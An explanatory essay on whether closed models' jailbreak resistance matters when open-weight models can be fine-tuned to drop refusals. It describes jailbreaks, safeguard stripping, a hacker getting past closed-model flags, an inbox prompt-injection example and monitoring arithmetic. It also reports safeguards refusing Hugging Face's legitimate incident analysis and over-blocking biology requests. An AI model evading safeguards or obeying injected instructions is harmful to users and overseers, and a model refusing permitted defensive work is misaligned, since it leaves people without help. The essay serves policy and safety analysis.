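# Does jailbreak resistance in closed AI models matter when open-weight models can be stripped of safeguards?

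## What safeguards on closed and open-weight models do

Developers release large AI models in two main ways. A closed model stays on the computers of the developer or a partner, such as a cloud company, and people use it by sending requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and alter it. Both kinds of model usually come with safeguards, which are measures inside or around the model intended to stop it from helping with harm. Developers of closed models have spent heavily on making their safeguards hard to get past. Researchers and companies disagree about how much misuse this prevents, because someone refused by a closed model can download an open-weight model and use that instead.

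In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular site for sharing AI models, was investigating a break-in. Its staff wanted a model to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, and they first tried leading closed models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the closed models were Opus and Fable, both from the American developer Anthropic. The staff then ran the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They did not have to defeat any safeguard to do this, and an attacker blocked by a closed model can also switch to an open-weight one.

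### The layers around a closed model

The innermost safeguard is refusal training. After a model has learned from a very large body of text in pretraining, the developer trains it to decline harmful requests. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of what it has learned in place. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, describes refusal as a thin layer of behaviour on top of knowledge that remains in the weights.

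The next layer consists of classifiers, separate programs that scan each request and each answer and can block either. Some developers also run classifiers on the model's internal activity while it works. *Path to Astra* (2026), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, says the company did this for GPT-5.6. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, show how separate this layer is from the model itself. They have the same weights, but Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who defend critical software, while Fable 5 went to the general public with additional safeguards. The two score about the same on tests where Fable 5's classifiers do not intervene. Where the classifiers do intervene, Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8, an earlier model.

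Developers also watch accounts over time, which lets them catch patterns that no single request reveals. They can warn a user, apply stricter refusals to accounts that look risky, or close the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the bans. Those figures cover every kind of policy violation, including use from countries that the company does not serve, so they don't show how often anyone attempted severe misuse (deliberate use of a model to try to cause mass casualties or very large damage, chiefly by biological, chemical or cyber attack). Monitoring can also have effects beyond the account being watched. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company used what it learned from malicious operations to strengthen its safeguards, and passed intelligence to authorities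 where it thought this appropriate.

Some developers also check who a user is before they allow sensitive work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives security professionals access with fewer blocking classifiers once they have proved their identity and described their work. The program has three tiers, and Anthropic reviews applicants for the highest together with the US government. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and Anthropic can restrict or withdraw their access. The program suits people in the position of Hugging Face's investigators, but only if they apply early enough, since Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days.

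### Jailbreaks and stripped models

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards were meant to prevent, without changing its weights. Suppose a developer has trained a supermarket's cooking assistant to refuse questions about wine. A customer who words a question so that the assistant recommends a bottle anyway has found a jailbreak, but the next customer who asks plainly still gets a refusal. A form of words that works for nearly every question about wine is a universal jailbreak. Jailbreak robustness is how much skill, time and money a successful jailbreak takes.

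Suppose the assistant's weights are public. Someone could download them and train the model to stop refusing questions about wine, or train it on a sommelier's textbook that the original never saw. If the forbidden subject were dangerous, both would count as harmful fine-tuning, which is further training that removes a model's refusals or adds harmful skill. A stripped model is a copy that has lost its refusals through changes to its weights. Its maker can upload it, and someone who has never trained a model can then download it and ask about wine directly.

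Researchers have also removed refusals from closed models by fine-tuning them through paid services that some developers offer, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out. But the developer runs the service, so it can inspect the training or stop offering the service. Open-weight models may also help people attack closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker may be able to study an open-weight model to find flaws in a similar closed one, without the closed model's provider watching.

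### What publishing the weights undoes

Most of the layers above work only when users access the model through the developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are public. Z.ai staff helped write the framework, so this is partly a developer's account of its own product.

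| Safeguard | On a closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Every user meets it | It stays in the weights, but anyone with a copy can train it away |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | They run on the developer's servers | The developer can supply them, but the user can switch them off |
| Account monitoring and bans | The developer sees requests and can cut users off | The developer sees nothing by default |
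| Identity checks | The developer decides who gets sensitive access | Anyone who has a copy can pass it on |

Before training, a developer can also keep dangerous material out of the data, a measure not listed in the table. Users cannot unlock a capability that the model never acquired, although they can still supply the missing information in a request. Tse and colleagues expect optional classifiers to prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users, and give honest companies that build on the model a starting point for their own protections.

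Some use of open-weight models can be monitored. The largest models need expensive hardware and some expertise to run, so many people rent access from a hosting company. The host knows which model it is running and, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, could work with the developer on some form of monitoring. This would do little about a determined group with its own machines. Fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from those models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. But they add that such a group can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, and people with far fewer resources can then download and run it. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for models without refusals, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*,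 though the count may include several variants of the same model.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two releases by OpenAI. OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can delete its copy of a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual users. But deleting that copy does not remove the ones on private disks, which their owners can share directly with one another.

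Safeguards are also harder to repair in open-weight models. When the developer of a closed model learns of a new jailbreak, it can adjust its classifiers or retrain the model, and every user gets the corrected version. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected file and hope that people switch to it, and those who want the uncorrected behaviour have no reason to. A safeguard in published weights therefore has to withstand every removal method anyone invents for as long as the model remains useful.

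The developer can therefore control an open-weight model only before publishing its weights. For this reason, Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access through its own service, and it published the full weights once the safety evaluations were complete. If somebody steals a closed model's weights, its developer can lose control in the same way without any such preparation. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

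### Uplift and marginal risk

To judge how much safeguards matter, we need to measure uplift, which is how much a model's help increases a person's chance of causing harm. As a harmless example, if a beginner picks a wine that suits the meal 20% of the time alone and 50% of the time with the assistant's help, the uplift is 30 percentage points.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what other available models and sources already allow. If a free leaflet would help a beginner as much as an AI assistant does, publishing the assistant adds no marginal risk, even if the beginner does far better with it than by guessing. Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open-weight releases by their marginal risk relative to closed models and older technologies such as web search. They reviewed earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and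 found that most had not clearly measured marginal risk.

The apparent risk of releasing a model or weakening its safeguards depends on the baseline used for comparison. A company about to publish weights can argue that people can already get similar help by jailbreaking closed models, while a critic of closed-model safeguards can argue that they can already get it by downloading open-weight ones. Each may be right about the decision at hand even as the total amount of available help keeps growing. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a substantial one over successive releases.

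### Three meanings of progress

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) set out a research agenda covering robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness included adversarial robustness, a system's ability to keep working properly when somebody crafts inputs to make it fail. Their examples included malware detectors and copyright filters, and jailbreak resistance is the same problem in a newer setting. They wrote that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks, but thought it might be practical to defend a system that its owner does not release and that attackers can only query, as with closed models. Developers now report gains on closed models, and how much credit these deserve on the 2021 agenda depends on what people count as progress.

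Higher refusal rates may mean that a technique works better. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of better training against the attacks in those tests, but weaker evidence about attacks nobody has tried yet.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that the company's product has become safer with Astra. It cites wider measures in support: stricter refusals for users whom the company has flagged as high-risk, repeat tests of old jailbreaks, and new rounds of automated attacks. Yet Astra is also the first model that OpenAI places at its "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI says Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A jailbreak of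 Astra would therefore be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak of its predecessor. The refusal rate alone cannot show whether the product is safer overall, because failures have become less likely but more damaging.

Or they may mean that society's total risk from misuse has fallen. This depends on what people do after a refusal. Some give up. Others keep trying until they find a jailbreak, move to a company with weaker safeguards, or download an open-weight model. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Total risk falls to the extent that people who mean harm end up with less help than they otherwise would. Bengio and colleagues note that effective technical safeguards do not ensure safety by themselves, since developers differ in whether and how they adopt them. Two people can accept all of OpenAI's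 figures and still disagree about total risk, and most of the dispute over closed-model safeguards is of this kind.

Safeguards can also obstruct defenders, and any estimate of total risk must count that harm. In the Hugging Face case, the intruder was a group of AI agents running on several of OpenAI's models. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the intrusion, but comparable safeguards at another company then hindered the investigation. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other defenders to vet a capable model that they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident.

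## The case that closed-model jailbreak resistance changes little

Because an attacker can switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face's investigators did, some people infer that stronger safeguards on closed models prevent little harm. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A determined attacker picks the least protected model that is good enough for the harm they intend.
2. Anyone with modest means can strip an open-weight model of its refusals, or download a copy that someone else has stripped.
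3. Open-weight models soon match last season's closed models.
4. So hardening closed models moves determined attackers to open-weight models without stopping them.

Premises 2 and 3 are empirical. Researchers can measure what resources it takes to remove refusals, and they can compare when closed and open-weight models reached the same test score. Premise 1 is partly a matter of definition, since we would hardly call an attacker determined if they gave up after one refusal. The empirical question is how many people who attempt serious harm are determined in this sense and know which other models they could use.

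Estimates of the capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match closed ones, broadly support premise 3. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that the lag had shortened over time. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) estimates that it is about six months and has been roughly constant for several years. These estimates cover general ability, and the lag in dangerous skills may differ.

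Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. They establish that an attacker can get slightly older capabilities without safeguards, which helps only if those capabilities are good enough for the attack. Open-weight models have been good enough for years for a scammer who needs fluent emails, but they may not be for a group looking for unknown flaws in well-protected software. The argument therefore also needs the empirical premise that open-weight models are already good enough, which can be true for some harms but not others.

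### The gap that open release leaves

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, posted a plan on an online forum for preventing catastrophic misuse of closed models even if jailbreaks stayed easy. The plan relied on attackers having to ask many questions. Suppose a biological weapons project needs 100 answers from the model, and the developer's monitors have only a 5% chance of catching each dangerous question. The chance that all 100 get through is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the developer would catch the attacker 99.4% of the time. (This treats each question as an independent chance. An attacker who found a wording that the monitors always missed would do far better.)

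A commenter who tested models for biological risk replied that Greenblatt had left out the hard part, open-weight models. Monitoring can't catch people who run a model on their own computers. The commenter also guessed that if a developer had kept dangerous biology out of the training data, someone could add it afterwards with less than 5% of the computing power used in the original training. If so, preventing the most likely misuse would require preventing the open release, unless researchers found a way to train models so that adding such knowledge took much more computing power. Greenblatt agreed, and added a note that his methods "don't help at all with catastrophic misuse of open source AIs". He hoped that developers would not publish the weights of models that made biological weapons substantially easier to build, at least until defences against such weapons were strong enough.

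Neither of them called closed-model safeguards worthless, but they disagreed about how dangerous open-weight models already were. The commenter thought that two such models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, might already be quite dangerous after harmful fine-tuning, and cited private tests of an altered model. Greenblatt doubted that such models changed the difficulty of making a weapon by more than a factor of four. He suggested a trial in which biology undergraduates would spend weeks on research projects, some with a language model and some without, and experts would judge the results. The commenter accepted that the claim rested on personal observation until someone ran an objective test.

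*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum essay from February 2026, extends the commenter's point well beyond biology. It replies to *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the risks of the next few years and proposes defences. These include training Anthropic's model Claude to behave well, running classifiers that block dangerous answers, and keeping powerful AI away from people who would abuse it. The forum essay's author complains that Amodei never mentions open-weight models in nearly 20,000 words. None of his defences works once a model's weights are public, and the author concludes that open-weight models are "quite likely to undermine most or all of the defenses" he proposes.

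This claim goes further than Greenblatt's, but it concerns whether the world as a whole has a defence. The author does not suggest that Anthropic should stop improving its classifiers. The author also does not support regulating open-weight models today, since they are a valuable public good and a check on the power of the largest AI companies.

Other people sound as if they hold the full conclusion but assert only premise 2. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless", but he also said in the interview that closed-model companies can use safeguards to restrict what users do. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, also emphasises the developer's continuing control over a closed model in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026).

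### Casper's case for working on open-weight models

In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper, an AI safeguards researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said he had come to think that making open-weight models safer was the most important use of safeguards research, and probably the most interesting. His reasons include premises 2 and 3, and he said open-weight models lag closed ones on benchmarks by only a few months.

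He also pointed to a harm that is already widespread, the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, has observed that offenders prefer open models because the models run offline and nobody moderates them. The substitution argument looks sound for this crime, because the available models are good enough and the offenders know about them.

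Casper and colleagues add that little research exists on safeguards specific to open-weight models, and they list 16 open technical problems. One more researcher may achieve more in a neglected field than in a crowded one. But Casper and colleagues also warn that researchers can at most hope to make safeguards onerous to remove. Jailbreak resistance also works by making attacks harder, so the choice between the two fields depends partly on where a year of work would hinder attackers more. Casper described progress on training models to resist tampering as very limited, though he was more hopeful about filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

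He could accept that closed-model safeguards work, including every gain that OpenAI and Anthropic report, and still advise a new researcher to work on open weights.

### The argument applied to hacking

Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, comes closer to concluding that closed-model jailbreak resistance changes little, though only for hacking. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren replied that forcing extreme safeguards on the leading closed models would not achieve much, because ordinary hacking no longer requires those models. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argued that governments should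 therefore concentrate on securing computer systems.

Uren's main example only weakly supports this conclusion. OALABS Research, a group that analyses malicious software, obtained the working files of a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past all of them. Uren writes that the hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, but cites no test of this. The files are good evidence that the two closed models had weak safeguards against this kind of request, but we can't tell from them whether stronger safeguards would have stopped the hacker or sent him to Qwen.

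Uren thinks the case shows that nobody can distinguish legitimate security work from crime without knowing what the user intends. He does not conclude that safeguards are ineffective. If he is right, identity checks may help more than training a model to refuse more often.

### Accidental and intentional harm

In December 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the philosopher Seth Lazar published an early, blunt version of this argument in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They defined model alignment as changing the model itself, mainly by training it on people's judgements of its answers, a definition that includes refusal training. They credited alignment with making chatbots fit for the public, because models had stopped producing offensive text for users who had not asked for it. But they called alignment "pointless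 against adversaries who can write code or have even a small budget", since such people can pay someone to fine-tune an open-weight model. They argued that even if governments banned every new open release, the models already public would be enough for scams and disinformation.

They therefore supplied the missing premise that open-weight models are good enough, but only for harms that never required an advanced model. They also thought alignment remained useful against casual adversaries, such as a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. Such a person uses whatever product is available and lacks the time or expertise to install and alter a model. The essay did not analyze classifiers, which developers of closed models now rely on heavily, so it is not an argument against them.

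In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued for a similar conclusion on different grounds in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link, may be an ordinary message about a deadline. Only the linked page is malicious, and the model that writes the email is never shown that page. To refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails. This argument would apply even if no open-weight models existed and nobody could jailbreak closed models.

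The follow-up is also milder about closed models. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that aligning models and testing them with simulated attacks was not useless, but that the main defences against misuse had to be elsewhere, such as in email scanners. They named monitoring as a notable potential advantage of closed models, partly because the prospect of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. They also wrote that developers had disclosed too little for anyone to know how well monitoring worked. Anthropic now publishes totals of banned accounts, but these are not enough to show how well it works.

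They also wanted separate comparisons of open and closed models for each type of misuse. Using Kapoor and others' marginal-risk framework, they judged the added risk from open models to be substantial for sexual images made without consent and low for automated discovery of software flaws. The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024, when models were far weaker at hacking, and it needs fresh evidence before anyone relies on it.

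### Worthless or misallocated

The argument has a strong version, in which gains in closed models' jailbreak resistance are worthless, and a weak version, in which some of the effort behind them would do more good elsewhere. Suppose a charity can spend $1 million on closed-model safeguards and prevent two of 100 expected attacks, or spend it on something else and prevent five. The strong version would be false because the safeguards prevent some attacks, but the weak version would be true because the other option prevents more.

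| Claim | Gains are worthless | Effort is misallocated |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers switch to the least protected model that is good enough | Nearly all dangerous attackers must do so | Enough must do so to leave much of the harm in place |
| People can strip open-weight models cheaply | Must be true | Must be true now, though research might change it |
| Open-weight models catch up quickly | The delay must be too short to matter | They must catch up soon enough to justify preparing for them |
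| Open-weight models are good enough | Must be true of every serious harm | Must be true, or become true, of some serious harms |
| Other work prevents more harm for the same effort | Not needed | Must be true |

Casper's position is a weak version of the argument with the extra condition that premise 2 is true today but could change. If stripping safeguards could never become harder, new research on tamper resistance would achieve nothing. Uren's position doesn't include this condition, because he wants the effort to go into securing computer systems.

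The weak version also depends on who is deciding. A researcher or a charity can choose between closed and open-weight models, but OpenAI cannot retrain a model that Z.ai has published, so it mostly chooses between protecting its own product and spending the money on something other than safeguards.

### Attackers who do not switch

One reply is that many attackers are neither determined nor well informed. The hacker Uren describes was careless enough to edit his own CV on a machine he was using for attacks. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, although they worry about highly motivated ones. Models already stripped of safeguards reduce the skill required, but a user still has to know they exist, choose a capable one and find somewhere to run it.

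People with more dangerous aims also use closed models. In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that someone had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News noted that Anthropic could discover this partly because it oversees the system its models run on. The company said it had banned and reported the accounts involved. A user who has been reported is worse off than one who simply switched to another model.

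However, this evidence only shows which model some attackers tried first, while the substitution argument is about where they go after a refusal. Developers usually cannot follow users who leave. To test premise 1 properly, we would need to know what blocked users did next and how far they got.

### Good enough for which harm

The other reply is that the capabilities an attacker needs from a model depend on the intended harm. Uren cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. The evaluation found it competitive with the leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws. On those results, making closed models harder to jailbreak would do little to stop a hacker from automating routine work, but it could still hinder one who needs to find previously unknown flaws.

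An attacker blocked by a closed model's safeguards may only have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, expects open-weight models to match today's closed models within a few years, however well vendors protect their own. Closed-model safeguards would then only delay a patient attacker, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders do in the meantime. In software, they can repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, believes this work accelerated after a wave of serious vulnerabilities came to light in October 2026. But Mcmurchie argues that some biological capabilities will be as deadly in 2035 as they are now. Delay helps against those only if people use it to build protections such as vaccines or better outbreak detection.

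Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, defended a much more optimistic view of delay in an exchange quoted in the February 2026 essay. He thought a minor lab might publish a model in 2028 equal to the best closed model of early 2027. He expected that governments and companies would by then have vastly more capable AI, and would probably discover a terrorist group that used the published model to build a weapon. The essay's author replies that this would require global surveillance, which no country could impose alone. The author adds that the first signs of biological uplift have already appeared, while the AI meant to protect us from it does not yet exist.

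## The case that closed frontier models are where severe misuse must be stopped

If only the best closed models are good enough for a particular attack, an attacker they refuse has no other model to use. People who think closed-model safeguards matter a great deal usually argue that severe misuse requires the most capable model, that this model is closed, and that every month its safeguards hold gives people another month to build defences.

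Aidan O'Gara, an AI safety researcher, made an early version of the argument in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023). He argued that people could use AI to cause a catastrophe, and found biological terrorism the most convincing example. He conceded that the models of 2023 lacked key information and might be no more useful to a terrorist than textbooks or a search engine. But Amodei had told the US Congress that he saw a substantial risk of AI filling in the missing steps within two to three years if nobody added safeguards. The existing safeguards were weak enough that students in an MIT class had got around chatbots' refusals on this subject within an hour.

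O'Gara did not expect a quick solution. Researchers had published thousands of papers on adversarial robustness over the previous decade, and Nicholas Carlini, a leading figure in the field, estimated that about 90% of the published defences were roughly useless. Even at sorting small pictures into ten categories, the most robust programs failed on three in ten after an attacker made limited changes to the pictures. O'Gara still thought progress was possible, particularly for closed models, because their developers can watch for suspicious activity, block users and respond to new attacks. He also pointed out that most people can't invent a new attack, so a defence that stops only the known ones still stops many people.

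He explicitly assumed that closed models would have more dangerous capabilities than open ones and that malicious people would be able to use the closed models. He thought both assumptions would probably hold for the next few years. He accepted that robustness does nothing to prevent harmful fine-tuning of an open model, so his case depends on the first assumption.

In the discussion below the post, he wrote that adversarial robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work. He wanted it alongside other measures, including removing hazardous material from training data, making companies legally liable for harm, and improving biosecurity.

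Greenblatt's monitoring plan, with its 5% chance of catching each dangerous question, began as a reply to this post. O'Gara answered that the plan relied on automated monitors, which attackers can also fool, and estimated the cost of using human reviewers instead. If a ChatGPT subscriber sent 300 requests a month and a reviewer spent 15 seconds on each, the review would cost $6.25 a month at a wage of $5 an hour. At $15 an hour it would cost $18.75, nearly all of the $20 monthly subscription at the time. A monitor that could reliably clear 99% of requests as safe would cut the cost to between 6 and 19 cents. Greenblatt replied that existing monitors were probably robust enough if attackers couldn't experiment against them. O'Gara agreed that this might be true at the time, but worried that it would change as models began to handle images.

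### Harms that need the best model

O'Gara's first assumption is easier to examine now that developers publish detailed tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released that September, compares three of the company's models with their safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that found a flaw in open-source software | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
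| Open-source targets on which the model took over the running program | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Attempts that produced a working attack on part of an old version of the Firefox browser | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

The three models found flaws about equally often, but the Mythos models were much better at turning a flaw into a working attack. An attacker who needs a working attack may therefore lose a lot by using a weaker model, though one who only wants to find flaws loses little. All three are closed models from one company, so we can't tell from the comparison how an open-weight model would do. The Firefox test also left out some of the browser's usual protections.

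Firefox also shows how defenders can use the delay. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws from that test in the next version of Firefox. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says Mozilla has worked with Anthropic all year to harden Firefox and that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs. By the time an open-weight model matches Mythos 5.1, Mozilla will have searched its code with Mythos 5.1 and at least one stronger model.

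Grinstead is a customer praising a product at its launch. He also says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results at finding flaws, so Mozilla's earlier searches had left plenty to find. Few software projects have Mozilla's staff or early access, and a fix protects only the people who install it.

### Amodei on open weights

In July 2026 Amodei addressed open-weight models, which the February forum essay had criticized him for omitting. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had just approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The US government was weighing action against open models, and dozens of companies had signed a letter opposing restrictions.

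In his post for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He thought this danger was the same whether or not anyone published the weights.

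His second worry was misuse. He thought open-weight models might carry a higher risk than closed ones, because they are hard to safeguard and monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. But he argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

He proposed mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wanted the tests to settle whether open models really are more dangerous and whether their developers can reduce the danger, and he mentioned promising research on training methods that might make open models safer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further and asks that governments have the power to block or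 deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

Amodei rejected the letter's claim that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where he feared that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly weaponize a pandemic virus with widely available materials, whereas defending against one would take years even if everything went well. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. He presented this as a concern that still needed testing.

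If Amodei is right about biology, however, a short delay achieves less there than it does in software. For example, if a defence took three years to build and open-weight models trailed closed ones by eight months, safeguards on closed models would provide less than a quarter of the time needed. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei, in a later post, estimated the gap between American and Chinese models at generally six to 12 months. His argument about biology therefore supports testing all capable models more strongly than it supports relying on closed-model safeguards.

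He acknowledges that the tests would also have to be global, because a developer outside the system could publish a dangerous model for everyone. He thinks China might cooperate, since a biological attack would threaten it too.

### What developers guard most closely

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

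Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had reached CB-1, while admitting that it can't be sure. In a test of virology knowledge that included images, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. The biologists who probed it were less impressed. Their median rating of its help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Knowledgeable users tended to catch its errors, while others tended to carry them forward, which matters a great deal because the threshold is defined by what beginners can do. Amodei's forecast to Congress now looks roughly right about the timing, but that rests on his own company's judgement, which errs on the side of caution.

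Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. It still restricted advanced biology research on the public version, because the model was strong in that field and the company was somewhat uncertain about its conclusion.

Anthropic tries to block the hacking skills that help attackers more than defenders. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the readable text that programmers write. It will not look for them in compiled programs, the form that most companies distribute, because people attacking someone else's software often have only that version. Some people examine compiled programs for good reasons, and Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will block some of them.

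OpenAI restricts Astra because of the "Critical" rating described earlier. A model can also get that rating if, given only a goal, it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. OpenAI reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test meant to involve known ones. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built a complete attack on a hardened browser. The company initially offered its most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers and planned to follow with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue.

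Restricted access limits what the public can get from the strongest model. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, gives the public no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, which usually answers the requests that the classifiers flag. The extra safeguards therefore withhold the additional hacking help that Mythos 5.1 could give. They can still matter for hacking after an open-weight model matches Opus 4.8, until one matches Mythos 5.1.

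These restrictions also hinder legitimate users, and Anthropic has loosened some of them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company changed Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 then blocked about 55% fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks inconvenienced users without adding any protection.

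The programmer antirez objects that restricting access can help attackers. People who maintain open-source software may not qualify for a vetted programme, so they miss bugs they could have found. Meanwhile, attackers with enough motivation get into such a programme or train an open-weight model for the purpose. Anthropic's decision to let the public version search source code partly answers this, because open-source maintainers have the source code. But the public version still won't do everything the vetted one will.

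### Attacks on the user's own agent

So far the attacker has been the model's user, but a third party can also attack a model that someone else is using. Many people now use models as agents, which read documents and take actions on their behalf. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize their inbox, and one email contains an instruction, in invisible text, to forward private messages to the attacker. If the agent obeys, the attacker gets the messages without needing access to the user's account.

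Open-weight models do not cancel this benefit, because the victim chooses which agent to use. An attacker can download a model stripped of safeguards but can't make the victim read email with it. If the victim's own agent runs on an open-weight model, its safeguards can still last, because the victim has no reason to remove training that protects them.

Gray Swan, a security company, measures resistance to prompt injection using 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, chosen because they worked well across different models. Anthropic reports that an attacker with one try succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, and one with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 tries, the success rate was 6.5% against Fable 5, released three months earlier, and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. For most of the other models, it was between 24% and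 53%.

These figures probably overstate Fable 5.1's resistance somewhat. Competitors wrote the attacks against other models, so someone who studied Fable 5.1 itself might succeed more often. Opus 4.8 also answered in place of Fable 5.1 in 23% of the runs, though it resisted about as well. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, attackers given 15 tries succeeded 4.1% of the time. A low rate can still mean many victims. If an attacker sent one email to a million agents and each had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying it, about 1,000 would obey. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI has acknowledged that developers may never completely solve prompt injection.

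A model that resists prompt injection may not resist jailbreaks equally well, because resisting prompt injection means ignoring instructions the user never gave, while resisting jailbreaks means refusing the user. But both are problems of adversarial robustness, so judging robustness research only by its effect on malicious users would miss its benefit against prompt injection.

### Models that check other models

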